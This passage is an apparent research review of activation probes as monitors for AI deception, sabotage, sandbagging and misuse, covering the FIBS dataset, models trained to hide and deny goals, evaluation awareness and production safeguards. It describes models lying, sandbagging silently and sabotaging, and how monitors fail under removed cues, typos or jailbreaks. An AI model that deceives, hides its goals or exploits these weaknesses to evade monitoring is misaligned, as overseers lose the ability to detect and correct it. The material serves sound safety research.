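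The controls a probe needs depend on what it can compute. Every monitoring claim needs error counts on realistic cases, and every tracking claim needs texts that separate the target from confounding features. The table lists the additional controls needed when a claim is about the model as well as the probe's score.

| Probe | What it can compute | To support monitoring | To support tracking | To support use |
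|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, linear | A weighted sum | Nothing further | Control labels; texts with all the clues but a false conclusion | Changes along the direction, compared with random directions |
| Sparse features | A sum of readings, most of them zero | Comparison with an ordinary linear probe | Features chosen and tested on separate data | Removal of the features, compared with equally many random ones |
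| Small neural network | Comparisons between entries | Tests on new kinds of text | Control labels, an untrained model, description length, other ways of labelling | Separate changes to each likely ingredient |
| Attention over tokens or layers | Combinations of things stored in different places | Long inputs; comparison with a good text classifier | The same as for a small network, plus cases with identical text | Changes at the tokens and layers the probe weights most |
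| Language model | Almost any inference, including from memory | Comparison with a language model that reads the text | Runs without activations; facts found only in the model under study | A separate intervention on the model under study |

### FIBS and the case for expressive monitors

*Telling FIBS* (October 2026), by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI, makes the fullest case for using powerful probes as monitors. It avoids some of the difficulties of labelling deception by choosing a narrower target, statements that the model believes to be false. Most of the falsehoods in the training data contradict something earlier in the conversation, such as a search result, so anyone with the transcript can identify them.

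Their dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. For about three-quarters of them, the team took a conversation from an existing dataset and added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" with a reply of yes or no. The first answer may be honest or deceptive, and that determines whether "yes" is a lie, so a probe can't learn the label from the reply alone. The rest of the dataset includes deception games and models under pressure to lie. The team balanced the labels, controlled for length and number of messages, and estimates that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Nearly all the transcripts come from models other than the ones being probed, and few include written reasoning.

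They trained four kinds of probe, all using activations from six layers:

- *Linear:* one linear probe per layer at the end of the reply, with the scores averaged.
- *Neural network:* the same arrangement, with a small network in place of each linear probe.
- *Covariance (EFC):* a probe that compresses the activations from all six layers at each token, then scores their average and how they vary together across the tokens.
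- *Axial:* a small transformer that attends across tokens and then across layers.

Accuracy at spotting sabotage by agents kept rising as the team increased the training set from about 3,000 transcripts to 153,000, with no sign of levelling off. Increasing the probe's capacity helped less consistently. On most of the larger models, the four probes' AUROCs were within 0.05 of one another. The exception was Kimi K3, where the axial and covariance probes scored 0.98, the neural network 0.94 and the linear probe 0.89.

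The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, two tests in which an agent pursues a hidden side task. The strongest monitors that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning scored 0.977 and 0.976, and they cost far more to run. These results support the claim that probes can monitor agents in settings like these, whatever the probes compute.

The team also tested falsehoods that nobody could identify from the transcript. On politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely, all four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. For this test, the researchers computed the score by asking a follow-up question, running the probe separately on the replies "Yes" and "No", and subtracting one result from the other.

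Because the linear probe succeeded on this test, the models themselves had probably combined the honesty of the first answer with the reply by the time they reached the reply, although the follow-up question may have prompted them to do so. If an activation held the two in separate entries, changing "No" to "Yes" would shift a weighted sum by the same amount in every transcript, and the contrast would not distinguish honest first answers from dishonest ones. (Squeezing the scores into the range from 0 to 1 could make the shift vary slightly.)

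### The same denial from two models

One test uses models that the team or other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two of these models deny having a particular goal, but only one of them has it, so its denials are lies and the other model's are honest. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, yet the axial probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995, flagging 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

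This rules out the main explanation for an oracle's success, because a probe that only reconstructed the conversation, or drew on general knowledge about it, could not distinguish the lie from the truth. The difference must come from what training did to the two models. The probe had learned mainly from falsehoods that contradict the conversation, so the result also means it was doing more than checking replies against the text.

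But training changed more than what each model believes about itself. A model with a hidden goal has practised denying that goal, and its activations may mark the goal as familiar. Either difference would let a probe separate the two models without detecting any representation of lying. In another test, the team compared each model's denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it did not have. This keeps the model fixed, but a probe that detected only familiarity would pass this test too. Even if the axial probe does detect a belief that contradicts the denial, it is powerful enough to compare the two without the model having done so.

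One of the team's own models can be used to test the familiarity explanation. It promotes a fictional company, Bird Labs, when its instructions say that the user is a business customer, and behaves normally for free users. It denies having this goal to both groups. The probe caught 94% of the denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free users, at a false positive rate of 2%. Familiarity with the goal can't easily explain the difference, since the same model is denying the same goal in both cases. The team suggests that the persona the model adopts for free users does not believe it has the goal. But the training also kept the model's behaviour for free users close to the original model's, so whatever it had learned about the goal, whether familiarity or belief, may have been inactive with those users.

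The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models with hidden goals, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on one trained to do badly at maths on purpose. After further tests, the team argues that this last model may not believe it has the goal until it sees an example of its own behaviour. With such an example in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. The explanation is reasonable, but the team proposed it after the probe had failed. By Cronbach and Meehl's rule, it needs a fresh test on other models whose beliefs researchers have established without using the probe.

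A simpler measure did about as well as the axial probe. The team asked each model whether it had told the truth and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this self-report and 0.908 for the probe. Because the probabilities are the model's own output, the difference between true and false denials must have affected its computation, at least after the team asked. To test whether that difference concerns lying or familiarity, researchers could train a model to pursue a goal and admit it freely. The goal would be just as familiar, but the model would have nothing to hide, so a probe that detects lying should give its admissions a low score.

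## Whether a monitor needs to be understood

The best probes in *Telling FIBS* catch sabotage very well, though nobody knows whether they detect lying or something that accompanies it. A company that wants to run one on its coding agents could reasonably ask why that matters. Its argument for going ahead would look like this:

1. The probe made few errors on the cases in its tests.
2. In use, it will read cases that differ from those.
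3. It will therefore make few errors in use.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because nothing connects the tested cases to the untested ones. A theory of what the probe measures could connect them. If the score tracks lying, and the untested cases differ from the tested ones only in ways unrelated to lying, the error rates should hold. Alternatively, the company could test nearly every kind of case, and then it would hardly need a theory.

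Some arithmetic shows what each approach contributes. Suppose a share *u* of true cases belongs to kinds that nobody has tested, and the probe's recall on the tested kinds is *r*. Its recall in use then lies between

(1 − *u*)*r* and (1 − *u*)*r* + *u*

If *r* is 90% and *u* is 20%, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 72% to 92%. The false alarm rate is more sensitive to untested traffic. If the probe flags 1% of the harmless exchanges it was tested on, and 5% of harmless traffic is of untested kinds, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.95% to 5.95%. Broader testing makes *u* smaller. A theory narrows the range of results to expect on the kinds that are still untested, which is why the National Research Council wanted one for the polygraph.

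### How much accuracy is lost in new settings

Researchers can measure how well a probe works on new cases by keeping whole datasets out of training. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this with 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The prompts included harmless ones, jailbreaks, requests for harmful content, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. A linear probe of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with the usual random split, but 0.912 when Fomin held out one dataset at a time and tested the probe on it. For three other models, AUROC fell by between 8 and 16.5 points.

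Part of the loss probably comes from probes learning to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so the source often reveals the label. A separate classifier identified the source from the same activations 89% of the time. But accuracy also fell on the mixed datasets, from 94.5% to 69.1% on one that is half malicious.

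Developers also have no standard amount to subtract from a test result. When Fomin held out a dataset of injections aimed at agents that use tools, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks, while the same kind of probe on a small Qwen model caught none.

A probe can rank cases well and still fail at a fixed threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a probe on AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents. The probe had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 true cases at a threshold fixed in advance for a 5% false positive rate. This is possible because an AUROC of 0.922 means that, on average, about 8% of harmless runs outscore a true case, so a threshold that only 5% of harmless runs exceed can miss every true case. Thresholds set for a 10% false positive rate gave actual rates between 18.7% and 20.0%.

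On a second benchmark, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold. That is too few to confirm even a 10% false positive rate, so Gao's procedure does not set a threshold.

A case can be new to a probe even if it looks familiar to a person. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe on 29 datasets to detect malicious prompts, then added about three small slips to each test prompt, such as a neighbouring key in the last word or a full stop in place of a question mark. Recall fell from 97.4% to 85.4% at a false positive rate of 1%. A language model that compared the edited prompts with the originals judged the user's intent unchanged in 94.6% of pairs. The combination of slips was a stress test, not a sample of real typing, but a hurried user might make any one of them.

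### When the score depends on the test materials

A good theory of a probe would predict in which new settings the probe will fail. Several studies have looked for such failures by examining which features of the test materials revealed the behaviour.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* covers sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task), sycophancy and bias. In many tests of such behaviours, the text includes either a system prompt with instructions to show the behaviour or written reasoning in which the model states it explicitly. Filtering out this text lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. Removing such text is already standard practice in evaluations of monitors that read a model's output.

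The researchers also trained models to behave in these ways without mentioning it. On those models, AUROC fell from 0.89 in the unfiltered tests to 0.51 for sandbagging, and from 0.74 to 0.58 for bias. Training may have changed how these models represent the behaviour as well as what they write, so the missing text may not explain the whole drop. Still, a developer who had seen only the 0.89 would have expected a useful sandbagging monitor, but it would have done little better than chance on a model that sandbags silently.

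The cue a probe relies on can be very small. An individual researcher audited a probe meant to detect whether a model believes it is being monitored. Its AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.50 when the researcher deleted a single tag saying that the user was on the free tier, but only to 0.88 when the researcher deleted a random stretch of text of the same length.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop for probes of malicious intent, whose AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when highly predictive words were removed. This result is harder to interpret than the one from deleting the tag, because removing those words from a harmful request can also make the request harmless.

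A monitor for agents would be especially valuable if it warned before the agent acted. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tried three methods that might provide such a warning, and none held up.

On Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, one direction separates a fine-tuned version of the model from the original with an AUROC of 1.000. Its score never crossed the threshold in 143 contexts checked just before the model's turn, or in 342 cases where the model went on to continue an unsafe reply.

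In one experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, unsafe openings were written for the model's reply, and probes were trained on the last token to predict what the model would do next. The prompt's subject area could be read from the activations almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for future behaviour had an AUROC of 0.801 and was right only 5.1 percentage points more often than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one subject area and tested on another gave no gain in five of six pairings.

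The remaining method used directions for emotions in Gemma-3-27B, in a scenario where the model could commit blackmail through a tool. The directions gave sensible readings, but two versions of the scenario that began with the same text had indistinguishable activations until the texts diverged. This is expected, because a transformer computes each activation only from the text so far. No probe can therefore warn of an act before the text contains whatever prompts it. Steering along the emotion directions affected the model's behaviour, but the evidence that this effect was specific to emotion weakened when the researchers compared the emotion directions with directions for cats, weather, sports and geography.

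These failures do not rule out early warnings by other methods. A probe that recognises dangerous situations can also be useful if nearly every agent in those situations goes on to misbehave, because flagging the situation then catches the misbehaviour. If most agents there behave well, the probe raises mostly false alarms. It also misses misbehaviour that starts in situations that look ordinary.

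### When tidy examples are poor stand-ins

Training examples can also differ from real ones in ways that no deletion would reveal. A model's written reasoning is unfaithful if it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. People have to annotate real examples of this one at a time, so researchers often construct their own. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) tested whether probes trained on constructed examples work on annotated ones.

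The researchers made examples in two ways. In the tidier version, they gave a model the correct answer to a maths problem, told it to write a justification, and compared the result with solutions the model had worked out itself. Both kinds of text ended in the same correct answer, and they removed the instruction before running the probe. In the messier version, they took problems the model had got wrong, hinted at the correct answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint.

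Probes could detect the instructed justifications in all seven models the team tried. The table shows the AUROC of probes of Llama 3.1 8B on the annotated examples, averaged over all layers.

| Training examples | Annotated, wrong final answer | Annotated, right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed justifications | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Unmentioned hints | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Only the 0.62 score was significantly better than chance. A probe trained on the hinted problems but given only the questions scored 0.41, so question difficulty probably does not explain the transfer. But the effect is modest, and it did not appear when the team repeated the test with maths problems on Qwen-2.5-7B. The benchmark is also small, with 221 annotated unfaithful examples from the two models they probed.

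Accuracy on constructed data would have misled a developer building a monitor. Of the two constructions, the developer would naturally prefer the instructed one, which was easier to control and classify, but Angdembay and colleagues found it the less valid stand-in for real cases. They recommend testing any constructed dataset against annotated examples before relying on it.

### What broad training data can do

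Many of these failures involve probes trained on narrow data, so one obvious response is to broaden the data. Suppose every lie in one dataset follows an instruction to deceive, and we add a second dataset in which the lies have no such instruction and some honest answers do. A probe that relies on the instruction now makes errors during training, and fitting reduces the weight it gives to the instruction. Each added kind of example can reduce the probe's reliance on a shortcut in this way, even if nobody knew the shortcut existed.

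The history of truth probes fits this account. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), a probe trained on one popular dataset of questions beat the model's own assessment of its answers by nearly 20 points on that dataset, but was close to chance on some of eight others. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) reports that training on many datasets at once gave decent results on new tasks, but that nobody had checked whether the resulting direction affects what the model does. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on one kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on other kinds of truth and falsehood, so it mostly ranked them backwards. A probe trained on all the kinds did well on every dataset.

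The most detailed evidence about breadth comes from *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026). Language models wrote the training conversations, and the probes had to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Checkervarty measured each probe's data need by its half-gain size, the number of examples it needs to reach half of its eventual improvement. The median was 22 for both high stakes and harm, and 164 for following instructions.

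To test whether following instructions is simply harder to detect, Checkervarty divided the examples for each target into kinds, one for each test set. For following instructions, one kind involves needless refusals, and another involves replies that use an outdated document. Checkervarty then trained separate probes on only the kind that matched the test set, on a mixture of all kinds, and on that mixture without the matching kind.

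| Target | Kinds | Half-gain size, matching kind | Half-gain size, mixture | Gain kept without the matching kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 4 | 7 | 8 | 95% |
| Harmful reply | 4 | 7 | 18 | 90% |
| Following instructions | 6 | 11 | 117 | 67% |

When trained on examples of the matching kind, the probes learned almost equally fast for all three targets. But they generalize much less from one kind of failure to follow instructions to another than from one kind of high-stakes conversation to another. Checkervarty estimates that this weaker generalization accounts for 79% of the gap between how much data probes need for following instructions and how much they need for the other two targets, or 66% when real conversations replace generated ones.

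A developer can estimate the effect before seeing any real traffic. Train a probe on one kind of example, test it on the other kinds, and call the resulting AUROC *T*. With *K* kinds, the mixture needs roughly

*R* = 1 + 2(*K* − 1)(1 − *T*)

times as many examples as the matching kind alone. If the probe transfers perfectly, *T* is 1 and so is *R*. If it does no better than chance, *T* is 0.5 and *R* equals *K*, because the developer has to pay for each kind separately. On real conversations about following instructions, *K* is 6 and *T* is 0.59, which gives an *R* of 5.1. The measured value was 4.7. The formula came within a factor of two on 12 of 14 test sets with real data and on 8 of 13 with generated data.

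The last column of the table bears most directly on the company's argument, because it shows how the probe performs on a kind of case left out of its training. For high stakes, the omission hardly matters, so a developer has some reason to expect decent performance on a fifth kind, even without a theory of what the probe detects. For following instructions, a third of the gain disappears. On real conversations, the probes kept 95% of the gain for high stakes, 76% for harm and only 51% for instructions. However, all these figures concern average ranking, and Gao's results show that a probe with a good AUROC can still have a useless threshold.

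### Where breadth runs out

When the argument for a probe is that it works on many kinds of text, the sample size is the number of kinds, not the number of texts. Fomin had 105,000 prompts but, after merging two of the datasets, only 17 held-out tests, with accuracy ranging from 42.8% to 99.6%. If the next dataset were drawn from the same pool as these, the chance that it would be harder than all 17 would be 1 in 18. That estimate doesn't apply to text from an attacker or a new product, which isn't drawn from that pool.

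Someone also has to list the kinds of conversation the training data should cover, and broad data worked much better when the developer already knew which kinds the probes would face. When Checkervarty's generators received only a definition of following instructions and one example, the probes' average AUROC was 0.71, even with 590 training examples. It was 0.84 when the prompt described the kinds of conversation in the test sets.

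Training a probe on a kind of input does not guarantee that it will work on that kind. Kramár and colleagues' table of missed attacks showed excellent results from training on long inputs. But they also trained their probes on attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and the probe they selected still missed 26% of such attacks in testing. The 29 datasets that David and colleagues used were not broad enough to protect against typos.

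A single probe may also be unable to handle everything in a broad dataset. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trains separate probes with different system prompts, finds that the best one depends on the type of deception, and recommends specialised probes. The truth probe that did well on every dataset had training examples from all of them, so its success does not necessarily conflict with this recommendation. It shows that a single direction can work across a known list of domains, but not whether that direction would work in a domain outside the list.

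### Accuracy and meaning can come apart

A monitor can be useful even if it relies on a shortcut. Suppose a company's agents always write out their reasoning, and a sabotage monitor detects plans in that reasoning. The monitor will catch sabotage as long as the agents keep writing their plans down. An imperfect probe can also be worth running. At a strict threshold, on datasets it had never trained on, Fomin's probe caught 53% of injections hidden in other material, while Meta's LlamaGuard, a text classifier with a similar false positive rate, caught 27%. LlamaGuard did much better on plainly harmful requests, catching 97% of them compared with the probe's 65%.

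A monitor can also flag cases correctly without evidence that the model uses what the probe reads, though causal evidence could help predict whether the monitor will work on new cases. If a model can't carry out a behaviour without certain information, a monitor that reads that information should work wherever the behaviour occurs. But experiments can show this necessity only for the prompts that researchers tried. Steering results are even weaker evidence, because a direction that pushes a model towards an act won't necessarily reveal the act in advance, as the emotion directions show.

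Evidence that a probe measures lying does not guarantee that it detects lies accurately. Suppose that a probe's score depends only on whether an answer is a lie, plus normally distributed random noise with a standard deviation equal to the gap between the average scores of lies and honest answers. This probe would pass every test for nuisance variables, but its AUROC would be 0.76, and at a false positive rate of 1% it would catch only 9% of lies. A probe that relied on a dependable shortcut could easily do better.

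Attempts to make probes more understandable have given mixed results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that sparse-feature probes were easier to inspect than ordinary linear probes but worse at detecting harmful intent in new kinds of prompt. Fomin also found that sparse features did worse on Llama, with an AUROC of 0.838 compared with 0.912 for ordinary activations, but they did better on Gemma. Sparse features once looked promising for finding misleading correlations in data, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods gave similar results.

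Identifying a shortcut does not always help to remove it. Fomin classified 14 of the 50 highest-weighted sparse features on Llama as shortcuts because their weights depended on particular datasets. Removing them changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, since other features compensated. Fomin also removed the directions that best identify a prompt's source, and accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points overall. It rose by 21 points on one collection of email attacks but fell by 34 on the injections aimed at tools. The information that identifies a prompt's source seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack.

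Understanding the mechanism did help in the study of typos. David and colleagues found that a typo rotates the activation at its own token by 43 to 56 degrees, and that the effect falls below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. Their probe read only the end of the user's message, where they had put most of the typos. So they added a short fixed text after the message, in a side copy of the computation that does not affect the model's reply, and read the activation there. This reduced the loss in recall from 12.0 points to 0.6. Broadening the training data to include typos left a loss of 3.7 points.

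That is a real but limited success for understanding. David and colleagues learned how a disturbance spreads through a text without needing to know whether the probe tracks malicious intent or something correlated with it.

### When a monitoring claim includes a tracking claim

A developer who can keep collecting labelled cases from the setting where the monitor is used usually does not need a theory of why it works. The error counts show whether it works, and a fresh sample will show if it stops working. Sometimes, though, the counts alone cannot support the claim that the monitor works, and the developer is also claiming, knowingly or not, that its score tracks what it is meant to detect.

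The most common case is a move to a setting that nobody has sampled. Suppose a company has tested a sabotage monitor on agents that write out their reasoning and wants to use it on agents that do not. Until it has labelled cases from the new agents, its confidence in the monitor rests on the claim that the score tracks sabotage whether or not the text mentions it. To defend this claim, the company needs to test only the nuisance variables that the move will change, for instance by removing the reasoning from its existing cases. Devbunova's evaluation probe, which responded to the layout of benchmark questions, would have worked well enough until ordinary users began to paste in multiple-choice questions.

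Tests for tracking leave a smaller gap between tested and untested cases than tests on ordinary transcripts do, because researchers choose the cases to separate rival explanations. For example, they can find out whether a monitor relies on saboteurs announcing their plans by testing it on a hundred transcripts with the announcements removed. Ten thousand ordinary transcripts would not settle this if every saboteur in them announced its plan. The result then applies to any new setting that differs mainly in whether saboteurs announce their plans.

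Developers also rely on a tracking claim when nobody can label the real cases. A developer who wants to catch strategic deception may have only instructed lies, role-play and models trained to conceal something. The error rates then measure how the probe performs on these stand-ins. To apply the rates to real deception, the developer has to assume that the score tracks something the stand-ins share with it, and the instructed justifications show how badly that assumption can fail. Even a few dozen well-documented real cases would be a valuable check. Without them, the developer should at least show that the probe generalizes between stand-ins made in very different ways.

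Some targets are inner states by definition, such as believing that a conversation is a test or intending to mislead. The flag "this model believes it is being tested" is correct only if the model has that belief, so scoring the monitor requires assuming some way to tell what the model believes. More data of the same kind cannot remove the assumption, because the labels depend on it. Predicting an agent's next action does not require this assumption, even though it seems to concern the agent's intentions, because anyone can check the prediction against what the agent does.

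Developers can often avoid the problem by choosing a narrower target that they can check against a log, as with false test reports. But a monitor for needlessly deleted files will miss an agent that intends sabotage but has not yet acted, which may be the case the developer cares about most. To catch such an agent, the developer needs evidence that the score tracks the intention, not just a low error rate on completed sabotage.

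## What follows from acting on a probe's score

A developer may stop an agent because a probe's score indicated an intention to sabotage when the agent had no such intention, and someone then loses an afternoon's work. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether harm from acting on a test score is evidence against the test or only against the decision to act on it.

### Whether harm counts against validity

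For Messick, harm from using a test counts against the test's validity only if it comes from measuring too little of the construct or from measuring something else as well. Suppose pupils who read poorly lose places on a course because a mathematics exam has long-winded questions. Their loss counts against the exam's validity, because the exam is meant to measure mathematics. If other pupils lose places because they know less mathematics, the loss may hurt them just as much, but Messick treats it as a problem of social policy.

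Mehrens objected in 1997 that judgements about measurement should stay separate from judgements about decisions. The journal editorial *On Consequential Validity* recounts Mehrens's comparison with a doctor who takes a patient's temperature. If the doctor then chooses a bad treatment, that does not make the reading wrong. On this view, a test's effects matter to whether anyone should use it but not to whether it is valid. The causal definition proposed by Borsboom and colleagues implies the same, because what people do with a score cannot change what caused it.

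Both sides would still agree that the long-winded exam is a poor measure. Mehrens could say so because reading ability affects the marks, whether or not anyone loses a place. The practical difference is that Messick wants the people validating a test to look for harm, partly because unintended effects are evidence about what the scores mean. If a cyberattack monitor keeps blocking harmless requests written in Polish, users' complaints may be the first sign that its score depends on language. So even someone who defines validity as Mehrens does has a good reason to collect complaints.

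When a probe-based monitor blocks someone with a legitimate purpose, the fix depends on whether the probe made a mistake. Suppose a cyberattack monitor blocks two people. One is a student who asked how a famous breach happened, and the probe reacted to the security vocabulary. A more accurate probe would fix this. The other person tests a hospital's defences for a living and asked for a working exploit, which company policy forbids for unverified users. Here the probe correctly identified a forbidden request, and a more accurate probe would block more testers. A way to prove who they are would help the tester.

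When acting on a probe's score causes harm, a developer can look for the source by asking whether the harm would remain if every flag matched its label. If it would, the fault lies in the policy or in the definition of a true case. Otherwise the harm comes from the probe's errors, though the threshold also affects how many people are harmed. A company that accepts a false positive rate of 5% stops fifty times as many harmless requests as one that accepts 0.1%, even if both use the same probe.

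*On Consequential Validity* suggests widening the definition of a test to include the reports people read and the training they get. In one of its examples, a consultant chooses selection tests that predict job performance well. A year later, the managers' hiring decisions turn out to be much less accurate than the test scores, perhaps because they misread or ignored the scores. Hurried reviewers could likewise misread or ignore a probe's flags, so its users need to know more than its error rates.

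### From a flag to a blocked answer

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (June 2026) describes what happens when a probe flags a reply. The two stronger of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, run with probes, which OpenAI calls "activation classifiers". For higher-risk uses, these probes read the model's activations while it generates a reply. If they detect a pattern that suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply before more of it reaches the user, and a separate check decides whether the content is harmful.

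| Event | What the system does | Who bears a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A probe flags the reply | Pauses it for the second check | A harmless user waits |
| The check finds no harm | Resumes the reply | Other people, if the content was harmful after all |
| The check finds harm | Blocks the reply | A harmless user gets no answer |
| An account reaches a risk threshold | Sends it for automated and sometimes human review, which can end in a ban | A harmless user loses access |
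| Nothing flags a harmful reply | Delivers it | Other people, who may never have used the model |

Another system scans every conversation in two stages. Fast classifiers, some of which also read activations, pick out messages about biology or cybersecurity, and a language model trained for this task then determines whether to block the reply. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that flags on one person's messages don't have to end access for everyone else.

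OpenAI reports that the whole system's recall is 94.8% for biology and 81.6% for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published at general release two weeks later, gives 94.8% and 80.6%. The test set mixes borderline conversations from real traffic, cases from OpenAI's investigators and synthetic examples. OpenAI deliberately made it challenging, so the figures do not estimate the share of real attacks that the system stops.

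We can also learn little about the probes from the whole system's results. The language model receives only what a first-stage classifier has flagged, so the first stage must have flagged at least as many test cases as the whole system caught. But any one classifier can flag a case, and the first stage includes older classifiers that do not use activations, so the probes could be responsible for most of the recall or hardly any of it.

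OpenAI gives no false positive rate alongside the recall figures. It reports that Sol avoided needless refusals on 98.9% of a set of harmless biology requests, but that test covers only the model's own refusals, not the monitors. In June, OpenAI acknowledged that its automated systems may flag some valuable defensive work, and pointed to programmes that give verified researchers wider access. In July, it added that the safeguards "can create friction for benign users", who can retry a prompt on a less capable model.

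The July card also reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much "potentially harmful activity" as earlier models' safeguards. The increase could come from blocking more attacks, more legitimate work, or both. To tell which, readers would need to know what share of the blocks a careful reviewer would uphold.

*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a similar fallback, in which an older model answers when Fable 5's safeguards trigger. They trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, counting both correct and mistaken triggers. A fallback makes each false alarm less harmful, which can justify a lower threshold, but users who are wrongly flagged still lose the stronger model on the tasks where they may need it most.

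Missed cases are harder to discover than false alarms, because a wrongly blocked user can complain at once, but the victim of a cyberattack may never find out that a language model helped. For this reason, OpenAI had the UK AI Security Institute attack the safeguards before release. In every round, often within hours, the institute found jailbreaks that worked across many cybersecurity requests. Its testers could see the monitor's reasoning and labels, which real attackers cannot. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak the institute reported, but the institute expects more testing to find similar ones. A recall of 80.6% on a fixed set of examples is therefore a poor guide to how well the system stops an attacker who keeps trying.

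### How errors can fall mostly on one group

A probe can treat one group of users much worse than others and still pass an accuracy check. Klein's most accurate surgeon-or-nurse probes also responded to gender. Suppose a misuse monitor gives harmless exchanges an average score of 0 and true cases of misuse an average score of 1, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 0.3. Some sign of identity, such as a mention of the user's religion, appears in 10% of exchanges of each kind and adds 0.3 to the score, a sensitivity of 30%. The developer sets the threshold so that the monitor flags 1% of all harmless exchanges.

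| | With the sign | Without it | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless exchanges flagged | 5.6% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| True cases missed | 4% | 23% | 21% |

A harmless user who mentions their religion is about eleven times as likely to trigger a flag as one who does not. Exchanges that mention religion make up a tenth of the harmless exchanges but more than half of the false alarms. Yet the monitor's AUROC is 0.988, and it would rise only to 0.991 if the monitor were not sensitive to mentions of religion. A developer who looked only at AUROC and the overall false positive rate would see nothing wrong.

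A second check can keep these false alarms from blocking replies, provided it does not react to the same cue as the probe. Even then, users who mention their religion will experience more than half of the unnecessary pauses.

Penalties for repeated flags make the inequality worse. The Gemini probe's false positive rate is 0.7% on ordinary short prompts and 6.7% on harmless security questions. Suppose a company restricts any account with at least five flags in 100 prompts. If the errors are independent, fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary users would be restricted by mistake, compared with about 80% of people who ask only harmless security questions. That is a thousandfold difference between the groups, though their error rates per prompt differ only about tenfold. OpenAI uses a variety of signals rather than a simple count, and calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool".

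The security researchers in this example suffer because of their work, not because the probe responds to their identity. Messick uses the term "construct-irrelevant difficulty" for cases where an irrelevant feature makes a test harder for some people, and considers it a major source of bias, distinct from real differences between groups. If one group sends more requests for attacks, even a perfect monitor will flag that group more often, so unequal flag rates alone do not prove bias. The figure to compare is each group's false positive rate, the share of its harmless exchanges that are flagged.

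That comparison still depends on the labels. If reviewers are also quicker to call one group's harmless requests harmful, they will record its false alarms as correct flags, and the measured rates may look equal. Edited texts avoid some of this problem. A developer can take exchanges that several reviewers agree are harmless, change only the words that indicate the user's group, and count how many cross the threshold.

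### When a report claims that a model knew

People act on understanding claims too, even if nobody is blocked or banned because of them. If a safety report states that a model knew it was being tested, readers will give less weight to the model's good behaviour in the tests.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines in detail a recent example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means the readouts contain no sign that the model treats the situation as a test. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak, or the model's awareness of being tested has no connection to anything it does. Scores of 6 or higher mean the readouts connect that awareness to a concrete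 choice.

Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A high score implies both that the readouts track the model's awareness of being tested and that this awareness shaped what the model did. A judge may find a plausible connection between a readout and a choice, but only an intervention can show that the connection is causal. The rise across models may also be due to the tools working better on the newer model.

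Suppose, as an example with invented behaviour, that a model misbehaves in 20 of 1,000 audit transcripts, or 2%, and in none of the 430 that the judge scored 6 or higher. If awareness prevented misbehaviour in those 430, a reader should exclude them and estimate the rate from the rest, which gives 20 in 570, or 3.5%. But if the readouts followed the layout of the scenarios, as Devbunova's probe did, and the scenarios with that layout happened to offer little temptation, the reader would have no reason to exclude them, and doing so would make the model look worse than it is. It would be more dangerous if the readouts missed awareness in many of the other 570 transcripts, because even 3.5% could then be far too low.

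Cheema mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness of being tested changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The criticism is fair, because without that estimate readers can't tell how much to discount the test results. If a model recognised every test but behaved the same regardless, there would be no reason to discount its results.

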